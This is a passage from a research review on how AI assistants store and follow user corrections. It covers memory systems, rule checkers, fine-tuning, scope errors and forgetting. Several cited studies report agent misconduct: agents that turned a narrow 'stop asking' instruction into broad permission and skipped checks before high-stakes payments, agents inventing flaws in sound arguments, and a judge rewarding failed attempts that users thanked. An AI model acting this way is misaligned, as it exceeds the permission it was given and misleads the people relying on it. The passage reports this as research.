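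Faults also become harder to trace. If a report uses the wrong revenue measure, the search may have missed a note, the model may have ignored an instruction, the adapter may hold an old rule, or a check may have changed a correct figure. Switching each of these four parts on or off gives 16 combinations to test. One part can also hide another's failure. If a program always inserts "USD", nobody will notice that the model has stopped writing it until the program breaks.

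A correction may also seem stable only because nobody has noticed that it is wrong. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small models every night on attempts that a judge had accepted as successful. In 97 two-week runs on shopping tasks, the models did worse the more failures the accepted attempts included (correlation −0.81). On customer-service tasks, the customers couldn't see the outcome, and one judge relied on their reactions. Of the attempts it accepted, 80% were failures for which the customer had thanked the assistant. An analyst who overlooks a wrong revenue figure may also thank the assistant, and the next round of training could make the mistake permanent.

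## Whether the model obeys a correction it has been given

Even when the "USD" rule is in the memory, turns up in the search and reaches the model's context, the model can still write the report on Beta without "USD". Zhou and colleagues call this failure to follow an available correction the access–compliance gap. People who favour training see the gap as evidence that text is too weak to change behaviour. People who favour text blame the way most systems supply corrections, often as loose excerpts from old conversations. People who favour coded checks expect some disobedience from any model and want a program to catch it.

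### Preferences that fade in conversation

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrefEval, an early test of this problem. In one example, a user mentions not liking jazz and later asks for travel advice on New Orleans, where many of the obvious suggestions involve jazz. The benchmark has 1,000 pairs of preferences and questions, chosen so that a standard answer would probably go against the preference. The researchers put up to 100,000 tokens of unrelated conversation between the preference and the question. After only ten turns, or about 3,000 tokens, most models followed the preference in fewer than 10% of their answers.

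Three of the strongest models at the time also answered restaurant questions, with and without a reminder of the preference. The table shows how often they followed it.

| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, with reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

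The reminder was only an instruction to consider what the user had said earlier, and didn't repeat the preference. Gemini could evidently find and follow a preference from ten turns back, but it rarely did so without the reminder. After 300 turns, the reminder no longer helped Gemini or Claude.

Zhao and colleagues also found that when models answered wrongly without help, they mostly gave generic advice that did not take the preference into account. Reminders and retrieval introduced a new kind of error, in which the model acknowledged the preference and then recommended something that broke it. Adding further preferences to the conversation made Claude 3 Sonnet follow the first one more often. The researchers suspect that mentioning preferences repeatedly makes a model pay more attention to all of them.

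Newer models still show the decline. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 100 invented users. Scores fell as the history grew from 2,000 to 142,000 tokens, and when users hinted at their preferences instead of stating them. At a fixed 142,000 tokens, models did worse when more of the unrelated talk came after the preference. At that length, a one-sentence reminder helped GPT-5 about as much as retrieval did, but retrieval worked better at 247,000 tokens. Guo and colleagues ran each test only once, and GPT-5 is more than a year old.

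In both benchmarks, the user reveals a preference in conversation and nobody mentions it again. A retrieval memory or a fixed instruction would put the preference back into the model's context, so these results are weak evidence against supplying corrections as text in general. The claim that edited models keep to a preference for longer than prompted ones is weak evidence for the same reason.

### When the rule is in the context

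Zhou and colleagues measured the gap directly, using 32 very long transcripts of one person's work with coding agents over about two months. They found 142 cases where they could pair a correction with behaviour that broke it. They turned 19 of these into test tasks, choosing only recurring complaints that made sense without the original conversation. The tasks included 29 checks, such as whether the agent cleaned up files, followed a workflow or kept to a style. The task prompts left out the corrections, so an agent could learn of them only from the rules or memories it received, which came from the other 123 cases.

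| What the agent received | Average compliance across six models |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Up to five memories retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| All 29 rules, as text | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules with explicit scope, plus checks | 70.1% |

Agents did what the user wanted in almost a third of cases without any rules, and giving them the full list of 29 rules raised this by only about 23 percentage points. Removing the irrelevant rules didn't help, which suggests that the list wasn't too long for these models. Even when given the relevant rule, they broke it almost half the time. Sometimes an agent recognised the preference but treated it as less important than finishing the task.

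In the last row, the rules state more precisely when they apply and a checker also examines the work, so the diagnostic can't separate the effects of these two changes. It also reflects a single user's habits, so another user's corrections might be much easier or harder to follow.

### How a correction becomes a check

The full system, TellOnce, automates the route from a complaint to a check:

1. A language model looks for a possible correction in the user's message. If it finds one, it reads the recent conversation to work out what the user meant.
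2. It writes a rule with the behaviour, scope, conditions and exceptions, and supports it with exact quotations from the user.
3. It compares the rule with those already stored, then adds it or revises an existing one.
4. It drafts a check that specifies when the rule applies, what evidence to examine and what counts as a violation.
5. It invents three to nine test cases. Another model call labels them without seeing the expected answers. The check goes into use only if the labels agree and the check gets every case right.

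In later tasks, the system can run checks before the agent acts, after it writes a file and before it replies. The system can block an action or send work back, up to three times per user message. The agent may appeal one verdict per reply.

In one of the paper's examples, a user wants the agent to keep comments that explain why a workaround is needed. A program retries a connection once because an old proxy drops idle connections, and a comment explains this. The check fails if the agent keeps the retry but deletes the explanation, and passes if the agent only rewords the explanation. If the checker has no copy of the earlier comment, it returns "unknown", which doesn't block anything.

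Corrections can still be lost or only partly captured when the system turns them into rules. In a separate test with 120 instructions that should have become lasting rules, the system stored 113 and captured the full meaning of 105. In another test, 12 rules were suitable for checking, but only 8 got a check that passed all its test cases. The other four could still guide the agent as text. When a language model did the checking, it judged 45 of 48 pieces of work correctly.

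TellOnce's purely programmatic checks are also very limited. They can only require certain fields in a structured reply, enforce a word limit or compare one field with a fixed value. None of these covers the analyst's "USD" rule, so TellOnce would have to use a language model to check it, although a custom script could do so with less compute.

### Violations and task scores

Zhou and colleagues then tested the whole system on two existing benchmarks. In ClawArena, agents answer questions and edit files in a workspace that changes as they go. In the part of MemoryArena that they used, agents plan trips for groups of travellers. Three simulated users with hidden preferences corrected the agents on one set of tasks. The researchers then froze the memories and gave the agents new tasks with no further corrections.

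The first four columns of figures show the percentage of questions on which the work broke at least one applicable preference, so lower is better. The last two show the percentage that passed the benchmark's own test. PGMem, a memory organised as a graph, was the strongest competing method.

| Benchmark and model | No memory | Mem0 | PGMem | TellOnce | Task score, no memory | Task score, TellOnce |
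|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8 | 83.1 | 73.6 | 34.7 | 77.4 | 77.2 |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 93.0 | 81.5 | 39.2 | 77.8 | 78.5 |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8 | 96.1 | 88.1 | 68.8 | 74.0 | 72.9 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5 | 53.6 | 36.5 | 13.6 | 57.5 | 56.3 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2 | 47.5 | 15.6 | 12.6 | 93.3 | 91.7 |
| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8 | 33.8 | 32.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 | 53.4 |

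TellOnce had the fewest violations in every row and hardly changed the task scores. That is a good result for users, who want the agent to follow their preferences without doing the task worse. But Claude Haiku 4.5 still broke a preference on more than two-thirds of the ClawArena questions.

Much of TellOnce's improvement came before any checking. GPT-5.6 Luna's violation rate on ClawArena was 54.6% when it received TellOnce's rules as plain text, compared with 83.1% with Mem0. Selecting the relevant rules reduced the rate to 49.8%, and the full system with checks reduced it to 34.7%. On MemoryArena, the plain rules already brought the rate down to 16.8%, and the rest of the system reduced it by only another 3.2 points. People who favour text are therefore partly right that existing memory systems supply corrections badly. Checks helped most on ClawArena, where the model often ignored even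 a clear rule.

The main weakness of this experiment is that one model, GPT-6 Luna, simulated the users, ran TellOnce's checks and scored the final work. TellOnce could therefore revise its answers until they passed a checker that probably missed the same problems as the scorer. In a comparison with five real people, the simulated users were good at deciding when to complain, but they identified the person's actual complaint only about two-thirds of the time. The methods also used different amounts of computation. In TellOnce's released plug-in for Claude Code, a check judged by a model can only raise an alert for later, whereas the experimental version could send the work back at once.

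Sharma (2026) got a similar result with *ContextCov*, which converts projects' instruction files into programs that intercept forbidden commands, search code for banned patterns and examine how the code's parts depend on one another. On 300 coding tasks, agents complied with 88.3% of the constraints with these programs, compared with 67.0% when they only had the instructions as text. When a model was asked to reflect on its own compliance instead, the rate was 50.3%, and its feedback cost 3.4 times as much as the programs' feedback. The programs didn't make the agents worse at solving the tasks.

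### Corrections rewritten as commands

Vahdat and Vaezipoor make the strongest case that better text can close most of the gap. Their benchmark, DC-Bench, has 71 scenarios from financial analysis and customer support. Each scenario teaches the AI agent on one company, Acme, and tests it on another, Beta. The tools return fixed results, so every memory system works from the same evidence. GPT-4 scores each answer against three to eight requirements, and the answer gets zero if it fails a programmed check. The main results use Claude Opus 4.7, with five runs per scenario.

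| Memory system | Compliance | Tokens added per request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0 |
| Mem0 | 12% | 25 |
| Zep | 15% | 4 |
| Plain retrieval from past sessions | 55% | 1,705 |
| With notes on which actions users corrected | 63% | 1,063 |
| With past decisions linked in a graph | 70% | 1,651 |
| With rules learned from the agent's own failed tool calls | 82% | 1,641 |
| With corrections compiled into rules and inserted where they apply | 95% | 159 |

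The final version writes each rule as a short command labelled "RULE". It gives the agent general rules in an invented exchange between user and assistant, and conditional rules in the system prompt. This version scored between 93% and 97% on five other models, including GPT-5.5.

The previous version put the rules from failed tool calls under a heading that called them mandatory, but supplied the user's corrections as raw excerpts. The agent followed the rules reliably but often ignored the corrections, which helps to explain the improvement in the next version. Vahdat and Vaezipoor conclude that a memory should tell the agent what to do instead of describing what happened. They guess that training in following instructions makes models attend to words such as "MUST", but they haven't tested this.

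They also tried adding a one-sentence reason to each rule. Compliance stayed the same or fell slightly on every model they tested. They think a reason leads the model to evaluate the rule and sometimes override it. This goes against the common advice to explain instructions, but the effect was small, and explanations might help with other kinds of rules.

Compiled rules also helped within a single session. On 54 of the scenarios, the researchers left the original conversation, with its corrections, in the context. The agent complied 69% of the time with the conversation alone and 90% of the time when it also had the rules. However, ten of DC-Bench's scenarios contain no correction from a person, and the agent has to learn from its own failed tool calls. On scenarios of this kind, the agent scored 0% with the conversation alone and over 80% with the rules. If all ten were among the 54, they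 would account for about 15 points of the 21-point gain, and the gain on the other 44, where a person gave the correction, would be about 8 points.

Capturing and compiling the rules takes about 25,200 tokens per scenario, but each later run uses about 5,600 tokens, compared with 11,900 for plain retrieval. The savings offset the initial token use after about four requests, so the approach makes more sense for a correction that applies every week than for one that applies twice a year.

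The 95% score should be treated with caution because the same team built the benchmark, the five versions of the system and the scoring lists. Each version adds several features to the one before, so nobody can tell how much of the last 13 points came from the wording of the rules and how much from their timing. Mem0 and Zep might do better with other settings. Plain retrieval already scored 100% in the QRR scenario, so it may be enough for a simple correction. The comparison also leaves out the simplest alternative, in which the analyst types the same rules into a fixed instruction file.

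### Corrections that oppose a model's habits

Some corrections are hard to follow however well a system supplies them. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), four simulated users worked with an assistant in 99 sessions over four simulated months. Each user had 14 preferences about how they wanted help, such as how much reasoning to see and whether the assistant should ask before acting. They revealed these preferences only through their reactions to what the assistant did. At certain points, the assistant had to choose a setting explicitly and then act on it, so the study could measure whether it knew a preference separately from whether it followed it.

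With no memory, the assistants chose the right setting 49.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for random choice. With any of three retrieval-based memory systems, including Mem0, they stayed at about 50%. With a memory file that the model read in full, they reached 59.2%. Retrieval supplied an applicable preference in only 7 of 334 sampled cases, compared with 60 of 111 for the file. In one case, a user had objected to an unrequested reminder, and plain retrieval later retrieved the reminder but not the objection.

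Li and colleagues then told the models the right setting, so that memory no longer mattered. The models chose it almost every time, but for five of the 30 settings, only 60% of the replies that followed a correct choice were good enough, compared with 95% for the other settings. Three of these five ask the assistant to hide its reasoning, be terse or offer few alternatives, and the other two concern how it asks for missing information. One model chose to hide its reasoning and then added a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons. The analyst may therefore find it easier to get QRR from an assistant than to get a short report.

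A correction usually goes against what a model does by default, so tests that include rules the model would follow anyway overstate its obedience. To measure by how much, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, ran coding tasks with some rules withheld and recorded what agents did by default. For other rules, they relied on existing judgements about the default. They then tested 12 models on 256 rules.

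Every model did worse on the rules that opposed the default. Compliance ranged from 72.1% to 85.9% across all rules, and from 66.1% to 78.6% on the opposing rules. On average, compliance with the opposing rules was 5.8 points lower than the overall figure, but about 12 points lower than compliance with the remaining rules, because the opposing rules made up about half of the overall results. The exact scores are uncertain because a language model judged most of the results, and a different judge agreed with it only 62.1% of the time. However, on the results that programs alone could score, the average gap between overall and opposing-rule scores was larger, at 13.1 points.

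Compliance is similarly uneven in real projects. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) used scripts to test whether agents' code changes followed the instruction files in 268 projects. The agents complied more often than not, but the instructions divided sharply into those they followed consistently and those they never followed. A small, equal chance of failure for every rule would not produce that pattern. The analyst could therefore watch the first few reports after giving a correction and add a check if the assistant keeps ignoring it.

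A rule can also seem to work when the model no longer needs it. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) replayed five past mistakes by agents in one personal project, with and without the rule or check that had fixed each one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed four of the tasks and avoided the mistake in three of them even without the fix. In the fourth, an out-of-date count in the documentation returned when the check was removed, and the check caught it every time when it was present. On the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, a written rule about how long tasks take did not reduce the agent's inflated estimates. With three runs per condition, these results are anecdotal, but they show why a test of obedience needs a version without the correction.

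### The missing comparison with training

Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Vahdat and Vaezipoor compared their systems with a model trained on the corrections. Their results show that some ways of supplying text work better than others, but not that text works better than training.

In PrefEval, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Mistral-7B, on preference-following answers from 80% of the benchmark's topics, then tested it on the rest. Without any reminder, it followed preferences better than the original model did with retrieval. Training with ten unrelated turns between preference and question also helped it follow preferences across gaps of up to 70 turns. But each preference was still in the context, so the model had learned to use whatever preferences a user stated rather than to store any one person's corrections. The experiment supports keeping corrections as text in the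 context and training the model to follow them.

The best argument for personal training is that some habits persist even when a model has the right setting. If an assistant selects the terse setting and still writes too much, better search can't help, and a program that counts words can't write a good short answer. Training can change the habit. Kleine Buening and colleagues' trained model, which matched a copy with the user's profile in its context, suggests that this can work for style. It doesn't show that training would make a model follow a conditional rule, such as the QRR correction, more reliably than a well-timed command would. One direct test would be to train an adapter on DC-Bench's Acme corrections, ask it about Beta with an empty context, and compare the result with the same corrections supplied as rules, with and without checks.

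## Whether a correction reaches the right new cases

An assistant that remembers the QRR correction can still misjudge which reports it applies to. It can fail to apply the correction to a case within scope, such as Beta, or over-generalise by using QRR for a corner shop.

Suppose the analyst asks for 40 reports next month, 10 on enterprise clients and 30 on small businesses, and the correction to use QRR applies only to enterprise clients. If the assistant uses QRR in 9 of the enterprise reports and 6 of the small-business reports, compliance is 90%, but it over-generalises to 20% of the small-business reports. In total, 7 of the 40 reports use the wrong measure, 6 of them because of over-generalisation.

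Reducing one error often increases the other. An assistant that used QRR for everyone would never miss an enterprise client, and one that ignored the correction would never over-generalise, so a fair test has to measure both errors.

### The same text in context and in training

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on conclusions that followed from a text but didn't appear in it. The model received the same text either in its context or as fine-tuning data. The tests used invented facts and nonsense words so that the model couldn't already know the answers.

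In one test, a text gave each fictional celebrity's name followed by a description, and the model had to pick the right name from a description. The model was nearly always right with the text in its context and almost never right after ordinary fine-tuning on it.

In another test, closer to the QRR correction, the model had to conclude that all troff are yomp from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". An assistant needs a similar step to get from "use QRR for enterprise clients" and "Beta is an enterprise client" to using QRR for Beta. The model again did much better with the text in its context. The advantage was smaller on a larger collection of linked facts, and it nearly disappeared when the text contained only one fact about a category.

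Corrections are more like procedures than facts. In preliminary experiments with an invented mathematical procedure, teaching the procedure in context also worked better than fine-tuning, especially when there were few examples. This result is probably the most relevant to corrections, which usually come with few examples or none.

Better training data closed much of the gap between fine-tuning and putting the text in context. Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the training text and write out rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions, then added these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then often matched or beat context. For the QRR correction, a developer could have a model work out what the rule implies for dozens of imaginary clients and train on the results. The main limitation is that Lampinen and colleagues tested only one model, which is now old.

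Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, got a result more favourable to training. They taught 18 open-weight models artificial languages, in which strings of symbols follow a strict grammar. A model did well if it gave grammatical strings a higher probability than slightly wrong ones. Fine-tuning generally beat in-context learning on new strings from the language the model had learned. On other languages the two methods did equally well, and both worked only if the new language was close to the learned one.

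Ghosh and colleagues think earlier comparisons conflict partly because they were unfair. Some gave the two methods different numbers of examples, some used models of different sizes, and some stopped fine-tuning too early.

The two studies are compatible. Fine-tuning is good at producing more of what its examples contain, and Ghosh and colleagues supplied up to 1,024 examples. Lampinen and colleagues tested steps that no example contained. A one-sentence correction is more like the Lampinen case, unless someone first writes examples for it.

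*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) gives a theoretical limit on the benefit of fine-tuning. Under its assumptions, if all the examples fit in the context and the model retains them, fine-tuning can improve performance by at most the amount the model loses by using them badly. One user's corrections usually fit, so the best reason to train them in would be that the model fails to use them in context, as often happens in tests of whether models follow instructions.

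### Training on where a correction stops

Most fine-tuning data consists of cases where the new behaviour is right, so the model may learn to apply it everywhere. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, addressed this with a method called Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization (C3PO). It starts from a single sentence of feedback, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss", and works as follows:

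1. GPT-4 writes requests that are in scope and others that are near scope, meaning that they look similar but the feedback doesn't apply. If the feedback is to answer Python coding questions with code alone, a request for a Python program is in scope and a question about C++ libraries is near scope.
2. An existing dataset supplies unrelated, out-of-scope requests, such as a question about the Haitian revolution.
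3. The model answers every request without the feedback. For in-scope requests, it also revises its answer to follow the feedback.
4. Training teaches the model to prefer the revised answers in scope and to keep its original answers everywhere else.

The quantity that training tries to reduce, called the loss, has three parts:

loss = L(in scope) + λ₁ L(out of scope) + λ₂ L(near scope)

The in-scope part uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The other two parts are penalties, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂, that grow as the model's original answers become less probable. For the QRR correction, the near-scope requests would include revenue reports on small businesses. If the model started using QRR in those reports, its original answers would become less probable and the loss would rise.

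Stephan and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on 100 pieces of feedback. The in-scope score measures how much better the model followed the feedback than before, with a maximum of 1. The outside-scope score measures how much its behaviour changed where it shouldn't have. The overall score is the average of the in-scope score and one minus the outside-scope score.

| Method | In scope | Outside scope | Overall |
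|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the context | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| The same, after reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Context distillation | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Context distillation with out-of-scope examples | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| DPO without the penalties | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

The model followed feedback best when the feedback was in its context, but it also often applied it where it wasn't relevant, despite an instruction in the prompt not to. C3PO reduced these unwanted changes by much more than it reduced obedience. A stricter penalty made the model follow the feedback much less well where it did apply.

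Mistral-7B is a small, old model, and current ones are probably better at judging when an instruction applies, so the scores for text in the context are mostly of historical interest. Near-scope examples will probably stay useful for longer, but they depend on a model guessing the scope from one sentence. If GPT-4 took "enterprise" to include medium-sized firms, C3PO would train that mistake into the model.

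### When a trained habit spreads

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real case of over-generalisation. While training ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors about goblins and other creatures. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI gave these rewards only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt.

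OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and had the same habit. To compensate for this training mistake, OpenAI added a fixed instruction to its coding agent, Codex, to suppress mentions of the creatures.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) investigated when this kind of spread happens. They fine-tuned 120 versions of two small models, teaching each version one of four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins, under one of 15 system prompts. Behaviour learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other prompts, while behaviour learned under some other prompts stayed limited to those prompts.

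Before training, the researchers measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state. The greater the distance, the less the behaviour spread, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. They suggest that a default persona influences the model in every context, so training that changes this persona changes behaviour everywhere. A penalty for moving away from a reference persona could largely prevent the spread.

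If this is right, training a correction under an ordinary assistant prompt will tend to make the model apply it generally. That suits the "USD" rule but is risky for the QRR rule. However, the experiments varied the system prompt, whereas the QRR rule depends on which client a request is about. A model might find a boundary between clients easier or harder to learn than one between system prompts.

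### Separate adapters for requirements and refinements

To limit over-generalisation, SLIFT, the system that Li and colleagues present in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, splits each user message into parts and compares each part with the original request:

- A requirement is something every fully valid answer must satisfy, such as a factual correction or a length limit.
- A refinement is compatible with the request, but an answer could be valid without it. An analogy from cooking is an example.
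- Unusable content is ambiguous, contradictory or unrelated, such as a sudden request for a poem.

Both of the analyst's corrections would usually count as refinements, since a report can be valid without QRR or "USD" if the request didn't ask for them.

SLIFT then trains two adapters. The first, the Generalist, learns the requirements as default behaviour through a form of self-distillation, with a penalty that keeps it close to the original model. The second, the Specialist, reads the request and the Generalist's draft. It outputs either KEEP, which leaves the draft unchanged, or APPLY, with instructions for a change. After APPLY, the Generalist revises the draft once.

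Li and colleagues tested the system on MemoryBench, which measures whether feedback on past tasks improves answers to new ones. The table shows average scores for Qwen3-8B.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 49.17 |
| Keyword retrieval of past sessions | 48.95 |
| Four memory systems | 43.01–47.46 |
| SDPO, which trains on users' follow-up messages | 49.56 |
| SLIFT without the Specialist | 51.88 |
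| SLIFT | 55.85 |

Retrieval and memory systems did slightly worse than using no feedback. Training with SDPO barely helped, so the choice of training method mattered more than the decision to train.

Another experiment shows how much the Specialist needs KEEP examples, which teach it when to do nothing. Li and colleagues trained Ministral3-14B on real conversations and tested it on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark. Without KEEP examples, the Specialist always tries to change something, and the score fell from 69.71 to 57.63, about 8 points below the untrained model. In the full system, revisions changed fewer than a fifth of the answers on every test.

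The researchers pooled feedback from many interactions, so these results don't show that SLIFT can learn one person's corrections. The Specialist has no record of who is asking, so it can't separate the analyst's rule from a colleague's. Developers could train a pair of adapters for each user, but each pair would have far less data. The memory systems also had to reuse sessions about other tasks, which is harder than retrieving a rule the same user gave for the same kind of report.

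Real feedback is also much less informative than simulated feedback. Li and colleagues found feedback that was relevant, specific and actionable, and that identified a problem, for 97.0% of the simulated tasks but only 50.4% of the real ones. Training on real conversations with SLIFT raised Ministral3-14B's win rate on new requests of the same kind by only about one percentage point.

### Memories in the wrong conversation

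Retrieval can over-generalise too, since a model may use whatever a search returns. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 200 questions where some of the user's stored memories came from an unrelated part of life, such as memories of school when the question was about health. Irrelevant memories affected the median model's answers in 53% of cases, compared with 4% for GPT-5.2 and 91% for the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B.

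The median overstates how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for difficult cases and counted a case as a failure if any of three answers went wrong. When they replaced the memories with randomly chosen ones, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12.

Stricter retrieval made models less likely to use irrelevant memories but more likely to neglect relevant ones. With no minimum similarity between memory and question, irrelevant memories affected 50% of answers, and models failed to make full use of relevant memories in 20% of the cases that needed them. Setting the minimum at 60% reduced irrelevant use to 0% but raised failures to make full use of relevant memories to 97%. Filtering memories with a language model worked better, reducing irrelevant use from 50% to 31% while raising those failures from 19% to 27%.

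Some models keep both errors fairly low without a filter. Claude Opus 4.5 used irrelevant memories in 18% of the difficult cases and failed to make full use of relevant ones in only 2%. GPT-4o used irrelevant memories at a similar rate, 13%, but failed to use relevant ones 53% of the time. A better model can therefore reduce the need to accept more of one error to get less of the other.

In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) examined why models overuse memories. Across six models, adding memory lowered scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. Some drop was inevitable, because an assistant with no memories can't misuse them, so the findings about how the models used memory are more informative. The memory systems retrieved entries even when none were relevant, and the models gave these entries more than twice as much attention per token as the user's question.

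Similarity was also a poor guide to relevance. For questions that resembled a user's interests but weren't about the user, the memory system MemU retrieved entries with an average similarity of around 80%. A request for a corner shop's quarterly revenue might resemble the QRR correction in the same way.

### Notes that lose their conditions

Most of these memories were facts about users. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to corrections. While an agent was doing a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, the user told it to stop asking for confirmation, and the agent wrote itself a note. In a new session, an agent with that note faced a simulated task with much higher stakes, such as making a large payment, where checking first would have revealed a problem.

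Without a memory, the agents acted without the necessary check less than 1% of the time. With their own notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without it in 66–81% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35–58%, depending on the type of task.

An agent can lose the scope of an instruction when it writes a note or when it reads one. Of 599 notes, 93.0% gave broader permission than the original instruction, as measured on a five-level scale. When Liang and colleagues gave agents the full transcript of the chore instead of a note, which preserved the original conditions, the rate of unsafe actions ranged from 10% to 60%. Full transcripts helped a great deal when the task involved a single action, but made little difference when the agent had to process a batch of decisions.

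The agents' mistake is partly understandable, because "you don't need to keep asking me" can sound like a permanent instruction. But the agents also skipped safety checks that the user had never mentioned and that they could have run without asking anyone.

Corrections about quality can spread in the same way. In another test, users complained that someone's uncritical feedback had let errors through, and the agents made notes to be rigorous. With these notes, Claude Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. An analyst who complains about one careless review might therefore get a second review that reports errors that don't exist.

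An obvious precaution is to store a rule with its conditions and the user's own words, as TellOnce does. Reading the notes is not enough to check them, because how broad a note looked didn't consistently predict how often agents acted unsafely.

### Teaching models to hold back

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model how to use memories. Pulipaka and colleagues found that telling models to ignore memories by default reduced irrelevant use but also suppressed useful personalisation. An automatically optimised prompt struck a better balance by telling the model to separate directly relevant, contextually relevant and irrelevant memories. *TRACE-Memory* (2026) selects memories before the model answers. It includes a memory only if that memory is expected to add something to an answer written without personal information, and it can include none.

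Other researchers keep the memories as text and train the model to resist irrelevant information about the user. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) does this for three models, using DPO. A judge selects the training answers based on whether they are helpful, whether the irrelevant information distracted the model, and whether they acknowledge that the information is irrelevant.

*Tell Me What To Learn* (2026) trains a memory to follow instructions about what to retain, such as only preferences on one topic. Its test measures accuracy, which is how often the model follows preferences it was meant to learn, and "leak", which is how often it follows preferences it was meant to ignore. The test topics never appear as learning targets in training, so a good score requires a general ability to follow such instructions.

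Restraint is still a problem for newer models. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) found that adding 40 sensitive events to the models' memories lowered GPT-5.5's restraint score by 2.5 points and Gemini-3.5-Flash's by 5.5 points.

To decide what counts as too much personalisation, researchers have to ask the people concerned. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, written with and without their memories. When the model had ordinary instructions to use memories where relevant, people preferred the answer with memories 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9%. When the instructions encouraged more personalisation, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The researchers had selected pairs in which memories made a substantial difference, so these figures don't describe all requests.

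Automatic judges chose the answers with memories much more often than the users did. Training a model on such a judge's choices could therefore make it overuse memories. The researchers instead trained a reward model, which scores answers, on the users' choices. It predicted clear preferences correctly 72.8% of the time, compared with 59.6% for a language model acting as judge. There may not be much room to improve on this. When ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later, they chose the same side in only 73.9% of the cases where they had originally expressed a strong preference.

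## What happens as corrections accumulate

An assistant that uses QRR for the right clients today may stop doing so after the analyst adds fifty more corrections. If developers train corrections in, each new one changes weights that the old ones depend on. Adding a note to a memory doesn't change the old ones, but the notes accumulate over time, and some of them will be wrong.

### Why new training damages old learning

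A model uses many of the same weights to write a revenue report, a poem and a recipe, so a change made for one task affects the others. Ordinary training also measures only how well the model does on the current examples. If those examples are about tone, the measurement won't show that the model is getting worse at using QRR. This can lead to catastrophic forgetting, where a model loses what it learned earlier.

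Model editing makes the damage easy to calculate, because each edit follows a formula. ROME's update becomes very simple if C is the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike, and every key has length one:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ

The share of the change that reaches any other key, q, is now kᵀq, the overlap between the two keys. The overlap is 1 for identical keys and 0 for keys at right angles.

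Suppose a layer outputs [0, 0] for two keys that overlap by 0.3. The first edit should make the first key's output [1, 0], and the second should make the second key's output [0, 1].

1. After the first edit, the first key gives [1, 0]. The second key now gives [0.3, 0], because 0.3 of the change has leaked into it.
2. The second edit has to change the second key's output by [−0.3, 1] to reach [0, 1].
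3. Of that change, 0.3 leaks into the first key's output, which becomes [1, 0] + 0.3 × [−0.3, 1] = [0.91, 0.3].

The second answer is now exactly right, but the first no longer is. One leak of this size may do no harm, since the right word only has to score higher than the alternatives, but leaks add up. Suppose a hundred later edits each make a change of length one and leak 0.1 of it into the first answer. If the leaks point in random directions, they partly cancel, and their total length is about √100 × 0.1 = 1, as large as a full edit. If they all point the same way, the total is 100 × 0.1 = 10.

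An editor that solved for both edits together could find a matrix that gives exactly [1, 0] and [0, 1], so the damage in this example comes from making the second edit without regard to the first. But a user's corrections usually arrive one at a time. They may also overlap more than unrelated facts do, because many of the analyst's corrections are about the same kind of report.

### How many edits a model can take

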